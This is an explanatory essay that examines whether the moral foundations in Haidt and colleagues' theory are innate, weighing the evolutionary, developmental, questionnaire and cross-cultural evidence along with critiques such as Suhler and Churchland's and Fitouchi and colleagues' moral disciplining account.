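# Are moral foundations innate? The evolutionary, developmental and genetic evidence

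## What is moral foundations theory, and what does it say is inborn?

Moral foundations theory holds that people are born with a readiness, produced by evolution, to develop several separate kinds of moral concern, and that each culture builds its own moral code on them. The best-known version lists five of these "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called sanctity in some papers). The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out the theory in 2004, and it later became famous as an explanation of why American liberals and conservatives disagree so bitterly.

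### The puzzle Haidt and Joseph set out to explain

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) started from both the differences and the similarities between moral codes. These codes vary enormously, as between Nazis and Quakers or headhunters and Jains, but daily life in nearly every society includes some form of reciprocity, loyalty, respect for at least some authorities, limits on violence, and rules about food and sex.

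Social scientists had two explanations for why different societies' moral codes share themes. Empiricists hold that children learn all of morality, and that codes resemble one another because every society must divide resources, raise children and settle disputes, and many find similar solutions. Nativists hold that evolution built knowledge of fairness, harm and rank into the mind, and that cultures differ in how they apply it. Both camps predict the same recurring themes, so the recurrence alone cannot show which is right. Haidt and Joseph proposed a modified nativism, in which people are innately prepared to feel quick flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of social events, and cultures develop these flashes into virtues such as kindness, obedience and chastity.

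They were also arguing with the main tradition in their own field, whose dominant figure was Lawrence Kohlberg. He gave children dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasoning (Haidt 2008, *Morality*). Kohlberg saw moral growth as progress towards a better understanding of justice. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care existed alongside justice and did not derive from it. Elliot Turiel then defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare, and classed rules unrelated to these as social conventions. All three assumed that morality exists to protect individuals.

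The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this covered only part of what people around the world treat as moral. He analysed how people in India and the United States talk about right and wrong and derived three "ethics", which Haidt and Graham (2007) describe in detail in *When Morality Opposes Justice*. In the ethic of autonomy, the moral world consists of individuals with rights and preferences. In the ethic of community, it consists of families, tribes and institutions, and people owe duties that come with their roles. In the ethic of divinity, it consists of souls housed in bodies, which people must keep from degradation. Shweder found that Brahmins in India judged it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, although neither act injures anyone or treats anyone unfairly.

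Alan Fiske, another anthropologist, proposed that people everywhere think about relationships through four models: sharing freely within a group, ranking people, keeping exchanges even, and trading at a price. Haidt had worked with both men and wanted to unite their theories. According to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the two would not merge because Shweder was sorting explicit moral talk while Fiske was analysing relationships. So Haidt and Joseph widened the search to five works: Fiske's book, a list of human universals by Donald Brown, Shweder's three ethics, a cross-cultural theory of values by Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky, and the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of the "building blocks" of morality that he saw in other primates. They listed the social situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees clearly approved or disapproved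 of, and counted one vote per work.

Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy got all five votes. Haidt and Joseph added purity separately, based on research on disgust, including their own. They mentioned loyalty to the group only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. The 2004 essay therefore proposed four foundations, as Haidt and Graham acknowledged in a 2007 footnote, although later papers credit it with five. The original list came from a careful reading of existing scholarship, and no experiment had identified those items as inborn.

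### Taste receptors and moral codes

Haidt and Joseph compared morality with taste. The tongue has receptors for sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury. Cuisines differ hugely, for historical reasons that include trade, climate and religion, but every cuisine has to please tongues with the same few receptors. In the same way, they suggested, people may have a small set of social receptors that produce a flash of liking or disliking when they detect certain patterns, such as a child in distress or a friend who never returns favours. A moral code is then like a cuisine. Nobody could predict it from the receptors, but they make some codes far easier for people to accept than others.

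One weakness of the comparison is that psychologists have to infer moral receptors from what people feel, say and do, whereas physiologists can find taste receptors under a microscope.

### The five foundations

The descriptions below follow Graham and colleagues, with some of the everyday examples from Haidt and Joseph.

| Foundation | What people react to | Everyday example | Typical emotions | Related virtues |
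|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and need, above all in the young | Distress at footage of hunters clubbing baby seals | Compassion, anger at whoever does the harm | Kindness |
| Fairness | Cheating and cooperation | Anger at a vending machine that keeps the money and delivers nothing | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Threats to the group, and betrayal of it | Pride in a home team and scorn for fans who switch sides | Group pride, rage at traitors | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
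| Authority | Signs of high and low rank | Unease at calling an elderly person by their first name | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Purity | Things that seem to contaminate body or soul | Revulsion at a story about someone who eats their dead pet dog | Disgust | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Graham and colleagues distinguish a foundation's original triggers, the events it evolved to handle, from its current triggers, which are whatever sets it off today. They use this distinction to account for reactions such as anger at a vending machine, which cannot cheat anyone, and concern for a seal, which is not a human child.

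Researchers sort the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups and institutions together. This division resembles Shweder's. Care and fairness support his ethic of autonomy, loyalty and authority support his ethic of community, and purity supports his ethic of divinity.

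### Four claims, and what would sink the theory

By 2013 the theory's proponents had condensed it into four claims.

Nativism is the claim that the moral mind has an inborn "first draft". "Innate" here means "organized in advance of experience" rather than fixed.

Cultural learning edits the draft. Graham and colleagues imagine two girls, one in a traditional Hindu household and one in a secular American one. The Hindu girl bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she will start to bow without thinking when she meets a respected politician. The American girl gets no such practice and may grow up with little feel for rank. According to the theory, both girls were born with the same authority foundation, but only the Hindu girl's culture built much on it.

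Intuitionism is the view that people usually make a moral judgment first and reason about it afterwards. Haidt and Joseph write that most people decide within a second or two whether Heinz should steal the drug, and only then look for reasons. When Haidt and Joseph interviewed American college students about breaches of purity taboos, the students admitted to flashes of disgust and then struggled to justify them. Proponents think people do reason about morality, but mostly to defend a verdict to others and seldom to reach one.

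Pluralism is the claim that morality has more than one root. Kohlberg disagreed, writing that "virtue is ultimately one, not many", and other theorists have tried to reduce all of morality to concern about harm. Graham and colleagues claim that there is more than one foundation but don't insist on an exact number, and they expected their own list to change. Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contribution). The split seems sensible, since many people want merit rewarded and also want less inequality.

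The 2013 chapter says the theory must be abandoned if any one of the four claims is disproved "or is generally abandoned by psychologists". That is an unusually frank commitment, though the second condition makes the theory's survival partly a matter of professional opinion. The chapter also offers a softer defence, that arguments over nativism "can go on for centuries" and a theory that keeps producing new and useful findings has shown its worth in the meantime. These are different standards, because a theory can be very useful for describing how adults disagree and still be wrong about what babies are born with.

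### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Most of those findings come from one instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a measure of the full range of moral concerns. The standard version (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, split between two formats.

In the "relevance" part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One loyalty item is "Whether or not someone did something to betray his or her group". In the "judgments" part, people rate how strongly they agree or disagree with statements, also from 0 to 5. One authority item is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Two extra questions, such as whether being good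 at maths is relevant to right and wrong, are used to identify people who are not paying attention. The total score for each foundation ranges from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

Scores on the foundations correlate with politics. Among some 80,000 American respondents in the data that Graham and colleagues report, conservatism correlated negatively with care (−0.35) and fairness (−0.44) and positively with loyalty (0.47), authority (0.56) and purity (0.58), where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations had the same signs in all twelve world regions they compared, but the respondents were volunteers who answered in English on an academic website and probably did not represent their regions.

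The MFQ cannot measure the inborn first draft of the moral mind. Graham and colleagues concede that researchers can only "read the finished books". A high authority score shows that an adult's morality gives weight to authority, but not whether the person was born prepared to do so or learned it at home.

### Adaptation, kin selection and reciprocal altruism

To say why a first draft should exist at all, the theory's proponents rely on three ideas from evolutionary biology.

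An adaptation is a trait that spread through a species because individuals who had it left more offspring than those without it. The taste for sweetness is a likely example. Children prefer sweet to bitter from birth, and the preference led ancestors who had to search for ripe fruit to a source of energy. Usefulness alone does not prove that a trait is an adaptation, because a useful trait may be a by-product of another trait or something people learn.

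Kin selection, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964, explains how natural selection can favour helping relatives even when the helper has fewer offspring as a result. Relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, so a gene that inclines its carrier to help them can spread through their survival. This happens when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper loses. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favours having one fewer child if that lets a sibling raise more than two extra.

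Reciprocal altruism, which Robert Trivers proposed in a 1971 paper, explains why unrelated individuals help each other. For example, a hunter shares meat today and gets a share back next week. If the meat is worth more to a hungry neighbour than to a hunter who has plenty, both do better over many exchanges than they would alone. The arrangement fails when one side takes and never gives back, so it works only among those who meet repeatedly and can withhold help from cheats. Following Trivers, Haidt and Graham connect this problem with anger at the cheat, guilt about one's own cheating and gratitude for a favour.

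Kin selection fits care most naturally, and reciprocal altruism fits fairness. Neither obviously explains obedience, dying for one's country, or disgust at harmless acts. Proponents therefore have to explain the binding foundations by other selection pressures, some of them much more disputed.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Moral foundations are innate" can mean three different things.

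The claim that moral foundations are innate can mean that children are born with some moral structure, which makes some moral attitudes easier to learn than others. Studies of infants and other primates provide the most direct evidence on this, because human culture has had little or no influence on their minds. Children could have such a structure even if the theory's list of five foundations were badly wrong.

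It can mean that the inborn structure has these five parts. This is a much stronger claim, and the questionnaire evidence for it is mixed. Atari and colleagues report that the five clusters the theory predicts describe people's answers to the MFQ better than one or two clusters do, but that the fit falls well below the usual standards. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, which covers later tests, reports that earlier models of the questionnaire all fit poorly. Even a perfect fit would show only that adults' moral opinions fall into five clusters, and a culture could teach people opinions that cluster this way.

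Or it can mean that differences between people are partly genetic, so that one person cares more about authority than another in part because their genes differ. Twin studies test this claim, but their results provide little evidence for or against the other two. For example, genes build two hands in nearly everyone, yet when people differ in how many hands they have, the cause is usually an accident. A foundation could likewise be inborn in everyone while the differences in its strength came entirely from upbringing. Conversely, genes that make some people more orderly or less open to novelty could raise their authority scores even if evolution had never produced anything specifically for authority.

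## What do "innate" and "modular" mean in the theory, and can the claims be tested?

To test whether some moral structure is innate, researchers first need to define "innate". Graham and colleagues use the definition "organized in advance of experience", which they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus. They also borrow his 2004 comparison of the mind to a book that starts as a first draft. They add that genes start writing this draft in the womb and continue throughout childhood, while experience is already revising it.

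### Other meanings of "innate"

In ordinary speech, an innate trait is one that is present at birth. Moral foundations do not have to be present at birth to count as innate in the theory, because genes continue to shape the mind for years afterwards. That seems reasonable, since adult teeth also appear years after birth and nobody learns to grow them. Nor does presence at birth prove that a trait is innate. Newborns recognise their mother's voice, for example, because they heard it in the womb.

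Some philosophers and biologists call a trait innate if it develops in much the same way across very different environments, as arms and legs do. Adult moralities fail this test. Graham and colleagues expect each foundation to appear in some form in most cultures, but they allow that a culture may suppress one, and they cite Nazi Germany, which treated compassion as softness. The "first draft" of morality that exists before experience might still pass, but researchers can only study people whose experience has already revised it. Some learned beliefs would also pass the test. For example, people everywhere come to believe that water is wet, but they learn this by touching water.

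Other philosophers call a trait innate if people do not acquire it through any psychological process, such as perception, imitation, conditioning or reasoning. The explanation for the trait must then come from biology. This definition is the closest to "organized in advance of experience", and the first draft has to satisfy it. An adult's habit of bowing to politicians is not innate in this sense, because it took years of practice.

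Marcus's definition leaves open how much organization there is, and of what kind. Even a brain that could learn any moral rule as easily as any other would be organized in advance of experience, since something has to do the learning. Graham and colleagues write that no psychologist today believes in a truly blank slate, and they place themselves near the opposite extreme, where the newborn mind already contains a great many specialized mechanisms. The disagreement is over whether any of the inborn organization is specific to morality, so that children learn some moral lessons more easily than others. Psychologists call this kind of readiness preparedness.

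### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

The psychologist Martin Seligman applied the idea of preparedness to phobias in 1971. Many people have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but few have phobias of hammers or electrical outlets, which may hurt people at least as often. Seligman suggested that humans quickly learn to fear things that threatened their distant ancestors.

This is hard to test on people, who have all heard that snakes are dangerous. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys that had never encountered snakes or flowers. They edited videotapes of a frightened monkey so that it seemed to react to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. The fearful behaviour was identical in both, so any difference in what the observing monkeys learned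 had to come from the object. Each observer watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions. The experimenters then put food behind the object and recorded whether the monkey would reach over it.

Monkeys that saw the snake tapes came to fear toy snakes, but monkeys that saw the flower tapes did not come to fear flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys came to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. Earlier work by Cook and Mineka had found that monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as fast as snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

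Graham and colleagues simplify slightly when they say that "young" monkeys learn the fear from a single exposure. The 22 observers were 4 to 11 years old and had 12 sessions. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because learning seems to have levelled off by the fourth session, and in another study Mineka and Cook found significant fear after only one session.

Experience can also undo the readiness. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, Mineka and Cook found that monkeys who had first watched a companion stay calm around snakes later learned less fear, or none, from a frightened one. This fits the first-draft image well. But *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a study of marmosets, cites several reports of captive-bred monkeys that feared snakes without ever having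 met one, which suggests that some monkeys are born with the fear itself. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes the support for preparedness in humans as "varying".

Graham and colleagues think moral learning probably works in the same way. They suggest that children easily learn vengefulness from angry role models but do not easily learn to love their enemies, even from twenty years of Sunday stories about a man who loved his. They may well be right, but the comparison is a poor test because children see revenge in real life, and see that it often works, whereas they hear about loving enemies mostly in sermons. Cook and Mineka could control everything their monkeys had seen before the experiment, but nobody can do that with children. Their experiment shows that preparedness exists in a primate and what good evidence for it looks like, but it provides no evidence about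 morality.

### Modules, strict and loose

The theory holds that the mind is prepared for particular moral lessons, and its proponents have usually called whatever does the preparing a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the term in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. His main criterion was that a module is sealed off, meaning it cannot draw on everything the person knows. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, illustrate this with a drawing in which a large monster seems to chase a smaller one down a corridor. The monsters are the same size, but a viewer who knows this still sees one as bigger. Fodor also expected modules to be fast, automatic and located in a fixed place in the brain, and he stipulated that they are "innately specified", as Butterfill (2007) points out in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development*.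 He did not consider ordinary thinking modular, because it can use any belief a person holds.

Most moral judgments are not modular in Fodor's sense, because new information can change them. Someone who sees a man cutting a woman open with a knife will be horrified, but will calm down on learning that he is a surgeon. Some purity reactions come closer to being modular. A person can accept that a man who ate his dead pet dog hurt nobody, and still feel disgusted.

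Evolutionary psychologists use "module" more loosely, for any mechanism specialized for a particular job. The stomach and the liver are specialized, although neither is sealed off from the rest of the body. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend this broader notion, called functional specialization, and complain that critics keep attacking it as if it were Fodor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that the looser definition leads evolutionary psychologists to find modules in far more of the mind than Fodor did.

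Haidt and Joseph adopted the anthropologist Dan Sperber's version of modularity, which drew on research into how birds learn their songs. Sperber proposed that many inborn modules are "learning modules", which produce more specific modules as a child grows up. On this account, the Hindu girl in Graham and colleagues' example starts with a learning module for rank, which generates an acquired module that links seeing an important person to bowing. A foundation is then a set of related learning modules, and most of an adult's moral modules are not innate.

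The theory's proponents do not insist on modularity. Haidt and Joseph (2022), in *La mente moral*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 chapter, keep the original title's hedge, "and perhaps even modules". Graham and colleagues write that "you do not have to embrace modularity" to accept the theory, only that evolution organized a first draft of the mind. They can certainly give up Fodor's version of modularity, but it is harder to see how they could give up specialization too. If nothing in the newborn mind is specialized for loyalty as opposed to fairness, the two are not separate inborn foundations, and a general ability to learn could explain both.

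Pietraszewski and Wertz want psychologists to stop using the word "module" for the mind unless they make clear what kind of description they are giving. They distinguish three levels of description. The intentional level describes a person who sees, wants and decides, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes cells and chemistry. They argue that Fodor's idea that modules are sealed off from the rest of the mind makes sense only at the intentional level, where there is a central "you" from whom some information processing is hidden. At the functional level every mechanism takes in some information and not the rest, so calling one sealed off adds nothing. In their view, the two sides of the modularity debate spent about forty years arguing about different things.

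Their advice seems sound for moral psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), where he calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers "specialization". That word makes the claim clearer but also weaker. Critics have objected that functional specialization is banal because it applies to everything, and almost everyone agrees that the mind has parts that do different jobs. Moral foundations theory depends on the much more specific claim that some of those parts evolved to do moral jobs.

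### The exchange of 2011

In 2011 Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland published a long critique of the theory's nativism. Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a more detailed account of moral modules, and Graham and colleagues developed the defence in 2013.

Suhler and Churchland objected that the theory's key terms were unclear. Graham and colleagues reply that the critics took "innate" to mean hardwired or insensitive to the environment, and that the theory's proponents never meant this. They also concede that their account of how moral knowledge is innate had been "vague or underspecified". The critics were right about this, and the reply fixed only part of the problem. "Innate" now has a definition that rules out some misunderstandings, but modules became an optional part of the theory, and nobody has said how specific the inborn organization must be to count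 as a foundation.

The critics also argued that any nativist theory should be "supported by, or at least consilient with" (in agreement with) findings from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, and that without this it is hand-waving. Graham and colleagues accept developmental psychology as a crucial test but refuse to point to genes or brain circuits. They write that nobody at the time could find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the differences in people's height, so nobody should expect to find the genes for loyalty. They add that psychologists discovered infants' knowledge of physical objects without identifying any genes for it.

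Their point about infants is a good one, since people knew that birds inherit the ability to build nests long before anyone could sequence a genome. The argument from height is much weaker. Geneticists have since explained far more than 5% of the differences in height, so the comparison no longer helps. Genes that explain why people differ also reveal little about a first draft that everyone shares. Graham and colleagues are also replying to a stricter demand than the one they quote. A theory can agree with neuroscience without naming a single circuit, and Suhler and Churchland complained partly that the proposed modules fit badly with what neuroscientists know about how brains develop. Functional specialization avoids most of that conflict, since a specialized mechanism need not sit in one place, but that also makes brain imaging less useful for confirming the theory.

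In her 2011 book *Braintrust*, Churchland traces morality to mammals' attachment to their young, which humans extended to kin, friends and strangers, and she thinks it unwise to add other roots without biological evidence. A 2013 review of her book and Haidt's in The American Interest objected that she had overlooked studies of infants and monkeys which suggest that fairness and authority may have separate origins. Both sides want evidence from biology, but they disagree about whether behaviour in babies and animals is enough.

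Suhler and Churchland's last main charge was that the list of foundations is arbitrary, because industry and modesty seemed to be equally good candidates. Graham and colleagues respond that they never claimed the list was complete. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a new foundation or show that two of the five should merge. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries received $500 each, for liberty, concern about waste, and ownership. Graham and colleagues compare the problem to the one facing astronomers, who know of millions of objects orbiting the sun and have to decide which are important enough to be called planets.

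Graham and colleagues may have conceded more than they intended with this comparison, because the number of planets depends partly on a convention. Pluto did not change when astronomers reclassified it. They say their task is to pick out the sensitivities most helpful for understanding moral disagreement. That is a sensible way to choose categories for a questionnaire, but it cannot show that a newborn's mind has five parts. The charge of arbitrariness was fair, and they answered it better by publishing criteria.

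### Five criteria for a foundation

In 2013, nine years after Haidt and Joseph's first list, Graham and colleagues set out five criteria modelled on those the psychologist Paul Ekman had proposed for basic emotions. They illustrated the criteria with fairness, which they believe meets all five "extremely well".

| Criterion | Their evidence for fairness |
|---|---|
| People commonly judge others on it, even when the act does not affect them | Hunter-gatherers, merchants and college roommates all gossip about cheats and people who take too much |
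| Violations set off quick, automatic feelings | Children who get less than another child often show it on their faces within a second |
| It is widespread across cultures | Nobody has found a society where reciprocity is not an important moral concern |
| There is evidence of innate preparedness, from other primates or from children too young to have had relevant teaching | Infants react to unfair treatment of others; the evidence from primates is thin and disputed |
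| An evolutionary model shows how it benefited those who had it | Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism |

A candidate that meets all five criteria must also be distinct from the existing foundations. In 2013 Graham and colleagues rejected a separate equality foundation because they thought fairness already covered equal shares.

The criteria differ greatly in how much evidence they provide about innateness. Graham and colleagues use the criteria about gossip and quick feelings only to establish that something is an intuitive moral concern. Quick feelings could not show that the concern is innate, because practice makes many learned skills automatic. Literate adults, for example, automatically read words in their own language, though they had to learn to read. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez similarly says that moral expertise often begins as conscious deliberation and gradually becomes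 automatic.

Wide distribution is better evidence, but empiricists expect it too. Graham and colleagues point out that every society has invented ways to carry water, so a universal practice need not be innate. They give extra weight to hunter-gatherers, whose lives may more closely resemble those of early humans. The evolutionary criterion is also limited, because a good model shows only that a trait could have spread. Graham and colleagues admit that an imaginative person could invent an evolutionary story for almost any candidate. They try to guard against this by relying on theories that biologists had already developed for other purposes, and by asking for extra proof for claims that a trait spread because it was good for the group.

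Preparedness is the criterion that bears most directly on whether a foundation is inborn, and the five foundations do worst on it. Even fairness meets it only in part, since Graham and colleagues call the evidence from other primates "more anecdotal" and note that other researchers dispute the laboratory results. Their table of evidence lists authority as "not yet shown in infants" and purity as "not yet shown" in either infants or other primates. They kept both on the list, which is fair for hypotheses still awaiting evidence. But by their own criteria, nobody had shown in 2013 that purity was innate, and Suhler and Churchland could reasonably ask why modesty should have to meet a stricter standard.

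### Findings that would count against innateness

The most useful prediction in the 2013 chapter is about learning. If there were no first draft, Graham and colleagues write, "all moral ideas would be equally learnable", and groups could invent any morality they liked and pass it on to their children. Researchers could test this with an experiment roughly like Cook and Mineka's with snakes and flowers, using the same amount of praise and blame to teach young children two new rules, such as one against taking more than your share of biscuits and one against stacking blue blocks on red ones. If fairness is prepared, children should learn the rule about shares faster, mind more when other children break it, and follow it for longer after adults stop enforcing it.

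If children in several very different societies learned and cared about both rules equally, that would be strong evidence against an inborn fairness foundation. If they learned the fairness rule more easily and cared about it more, the result would be harder to interpret, because a three-year-old has already been through many arguments about shares and very few about the colour of blocks. This is why psychologists put so much effort into studying infants.

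Timing provides another test. If a concern appeared only where adults taught it, and appeared earlier the more they taught it, learning would be the better explanation. Late appearance alone would not show whether a concern is innate or learned, since genes may still be shaping the mind during childhood. Graham and colleagues mention cooties, a children's game in which one child has an imaginary contamination and others catch it by touch. Similar games exist in several distant cultures and tend to start at seven or eight, when children become much more sensitive to disgust, and adults do nothing to encourage them. This is suggestive evidence that concern for purity is innate, but children also learn games from one another, and a game about germs is quite different from a belief in chastity.

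If a model of general learning reliably produced the same five concerns from only what ordinary children see and hear, there would also be much less reason to believe in inborn foundations, though they might still exist.

Many findings that seem to contradict the theory are compatible with it. A society with little respect for rank would not refute the authority foundation, because cultures can suppress foundations. A failure to find the relevant genes or brain circuits would not refute it either, because Graham and colleagues do not claim that researchers will find any. These exemptions make the general claim that there is some first draft of morality almost impossible to refute. Claims about single foundations are much easier to test. For purity, researchers would need to show that, before anyone teaches them to, children more readily moralize contamination than other unpleasant things,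 such as loud noise or bitter food.

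## What problems are the five foundations said to have evolved to solve?

Graham and colleagues trace each foundation to a problem that they think human ancestors faced for millions of years. People who quickly noticed these problems and felt moved to respond well would have left more children than people who had to work out a response from scratch. The case is much stronger for some foundations than for others. Biologists already had good models of care for relatives, exchange and submission before anyone built moral foundations theory on them. The step from disgust at germs to rules about sex and worship has much weaker support.

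### Care and fairness

According to the theory, care evolved because human children stay helpless for years. Its original triggers are signs of suffering or need in one's own child. Today people also feel compassion for other people's children, baby animals, cartoon characters with a baby's proportions, and faraway adults they read about in the newspaper.

The evolutionary account of care is the best supported of the five. All mammals look after their young, and Hamilton's theory of kin selection explains why. Kin selection also explains why people feed their own child before a neighbour's, but it does not by itself explain why they pity a seal. Graham and colleagues answer that the mechanism responds to babyish features wherever they appear. That is plausible for seals, but less so for adults in a newspaper story. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object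 that "care" combines kinds of help with different evolutionary causes, and they treat duties to family as a separate type of morality.

Fairness is said to have evolved so that people could gain from exchange without being cheated. Its original triggers were cheating and cooperation by one's own partners, but people now also get angry about strangers' dealings that they know of only through gossip.

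In a simple model, returning favours is worthwhile when two people are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that at each meeting, each person can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b, and that after each meeting the probability that they will meet again is w. If both help until the other cheats, each can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who cheats such a partner gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore yields more when w > c/b. If the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up, the chance of meeting again only has to be above one in three.

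Trivers's model of reciprocity is well established, but it covers only part of what people mean by fairness. Dividing a windfall between two people is a bargaining problem, and bargaining models predict shares that reflect each person's bargaining power, with equal shares only when their power is equal. Curry and colleagues complain that the fairness foundation merges this problem with reciprocity, and that the MFQ has no items about reciprocity. This is awkward for the theory because its proponents rely on Trivers's model to explain why fairness evolved.

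### Loyalty and authority

Loyalty is said to have helped people form cohesive coalitions. Chimpanzee troops compete for territory, and coalitions within a troop compete for rank. Graham and colleagues think such contests became far more decisive once humans had language, weapons and tribal markers. The original trigger was a threat to the group, but sports teams, nations and brands now arouse the same pride and rage. Graham and colleagues cite the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which Muzafer Sherif divided boys at a summer camp into two groups. The groups became hostile when they competed and made peace when they had to work together. The study shows how easily boys take sides, but these boys were about eleven and had had years to learn about teams.

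Researchers still argue over whether competition between groups counts as natural selection at the level of the group, but explaining loyalty may not require group selection. Hunters who can only catch large prey together all gain by turning up at the same place, but each has to guess where the others will go. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and leaders, customs and badges of membership help to solve it. Curry and colleagues explain loyalty as a solution to such problems. They also cite earlier anthropological data in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures. Coordination explains why people join a group effort much better than it explains why they die for the group, because a soldier who dies gains nothing from the victory.

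The authority foundation is said to have evolved to help individuals get on in a rank order like those of chimpanzees and many other primates. Signs of rank originally triggered the respect and fear that people now feel towards bosses, judges and police officers. Biologists' models of fighting explain why a weaker animal gives way. Suppose it has a probability p of winning a prize of value V, and would suffer injuries with harm C if it lost. It should fight only if pV > (1 − p)C. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning and C is half of V, the expected loss is twice the expected gain. The stronger animal also benefits when its rival backs down, because it avoids the risk of a fight.

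This explains submission but not respect, since someone who hands a wallet to a mugger submits without thinking the mugger deserves respect. Graham and colleagues add that subordinates gain from good relationships with those above them, which comes closer to explaining respect. The account also assumes that human ancestors lived in hierarchies for most of their history, although many recent foragers resist anyone who tries to dominate them. Curry and colleagues note that most cultures teach children obedience. This is ambiguous evidence for an inborn concern, since adults may teach obedience because children don't readily obey.

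### From germs to chastity

The purity foundation is said to have evolved to protect people from infectious disease. Graham and colleagues write that human ancestors ran greater risks of infection once they left the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. They could not see germs, but they could avoid common sources of them, such as bodily waste and sick people. Psychologists call the reactions behind this avoidance the behavioural immune system, and its main emotion is disgust. Most researchers accept that disgust helps protect people from disease, whatever they think of moral foundations theory.

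The theory needs further steps to get from avoiding disease to chastity and piety. Sex exposes people to other people's germs, and strangers may carry unfamiliar diseases, so a mechanism that errs on the side of caution might also react to unusual sex or to foreigners. Graham and colleagues list "deviant sexuality" and immigration among the present-day triggers. The link to religion is the idea that the soul can be contaminated too. Haidt and Graham suggested that people ruled by bodily appetites seem impure and less than human, and that disgust leads others to condemn them.

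Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022), in *Moral disciplining*, argue that disgust cannot explain most puritan rules. Much of the evidence linking the two came from stories about acts such as eating a dead pet dog or masturbating in a dead chicken, which people find both disgusting and wrong. These stories are full of cues to infection that real puritans seldom worried about. Medieval Christian moralists objected to lust because they thought its intense pleasure overwhelmed reason. Gluttons eat too much delicious food, which is almost by definition not disgusting. When researchers asked people to make up examples of sinful or lustful acts, most thought of germ-free ones such as stripping. People may call a "spiritually" impure act disgusting, but it does not make them feel sick or produce the facial expression of disgust.

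The word "purity" has also made the evidence harder to interpret. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio, Schein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 158 papers and found about nine meanings of the word. In 137 of the papers, purity involved disgust in some way. The MFQ includes an item on whether "someone did something disgusting", so any correlation between purity scores and sensitivity to disgust is partly built into the questionnaire.

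### Do countries with more disease have stricter morals?

According to the parasite-stress hypothesis, people who live with a lot of infectious disease benefit from avoiding outsiders and keeping to local customs about food, hygiene and sex, so they should care more about loyalty, authority and purity. Studies comparing countries have reported correlations in this direction.

Comparing countries can make weak evidence look strong, because countries are not independent of one another. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar climates and disease levels, but they also share a religious history and closely related languages, so they provide much less evidence than three independent countries would. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If disease and morality were unrelated, a correlation of 0.4 or stronger would arise by chance about one time in 250 across 50 independent countries, but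 about one time in four if shared history left only the equivalent of ten.

Poverty is a further complication. Poor countries tend to have more disease and weaker states, and people who cannot count on the police or a pension may depend more on family and community regardless of how much disease there is. Even if a correlation remained after these checks, it would not show that purity is inborn, since people can notice that strict rules prevent illness and teach the rules to their children.

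### Moral disciplining

Fitouchi and colleagues offer another explanation of puritan rules, which they call moral disciplining. Cooperation takes self-control, because cheating brings an immediate gain while the rewards of honesty arrive over many later meetings. People notice this, and they also believe that some habits weaken self-control, drinking for an evening and constant overindulgence in food or sex more permanently. They therefore condemn these habits as threats to cooperation and value fasting, modest dress and daily prayer as training in self-control. The explanation requires only that people hold these beliefs, which could be false.

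It explains why so many traditions restrict sex along with food, drink, gambling and dancing, even though several of these carry little risk of infection. It also explains more than the theory that puritan rules serve people's reproductive interests, for example by helping men control women or helping faithful couples keep rivals away. Fitouchi and colleagues accept that such motives lie behind many rules about sex, but puritans also condemned men's lust, frequent sex within marriage, and gluttony.

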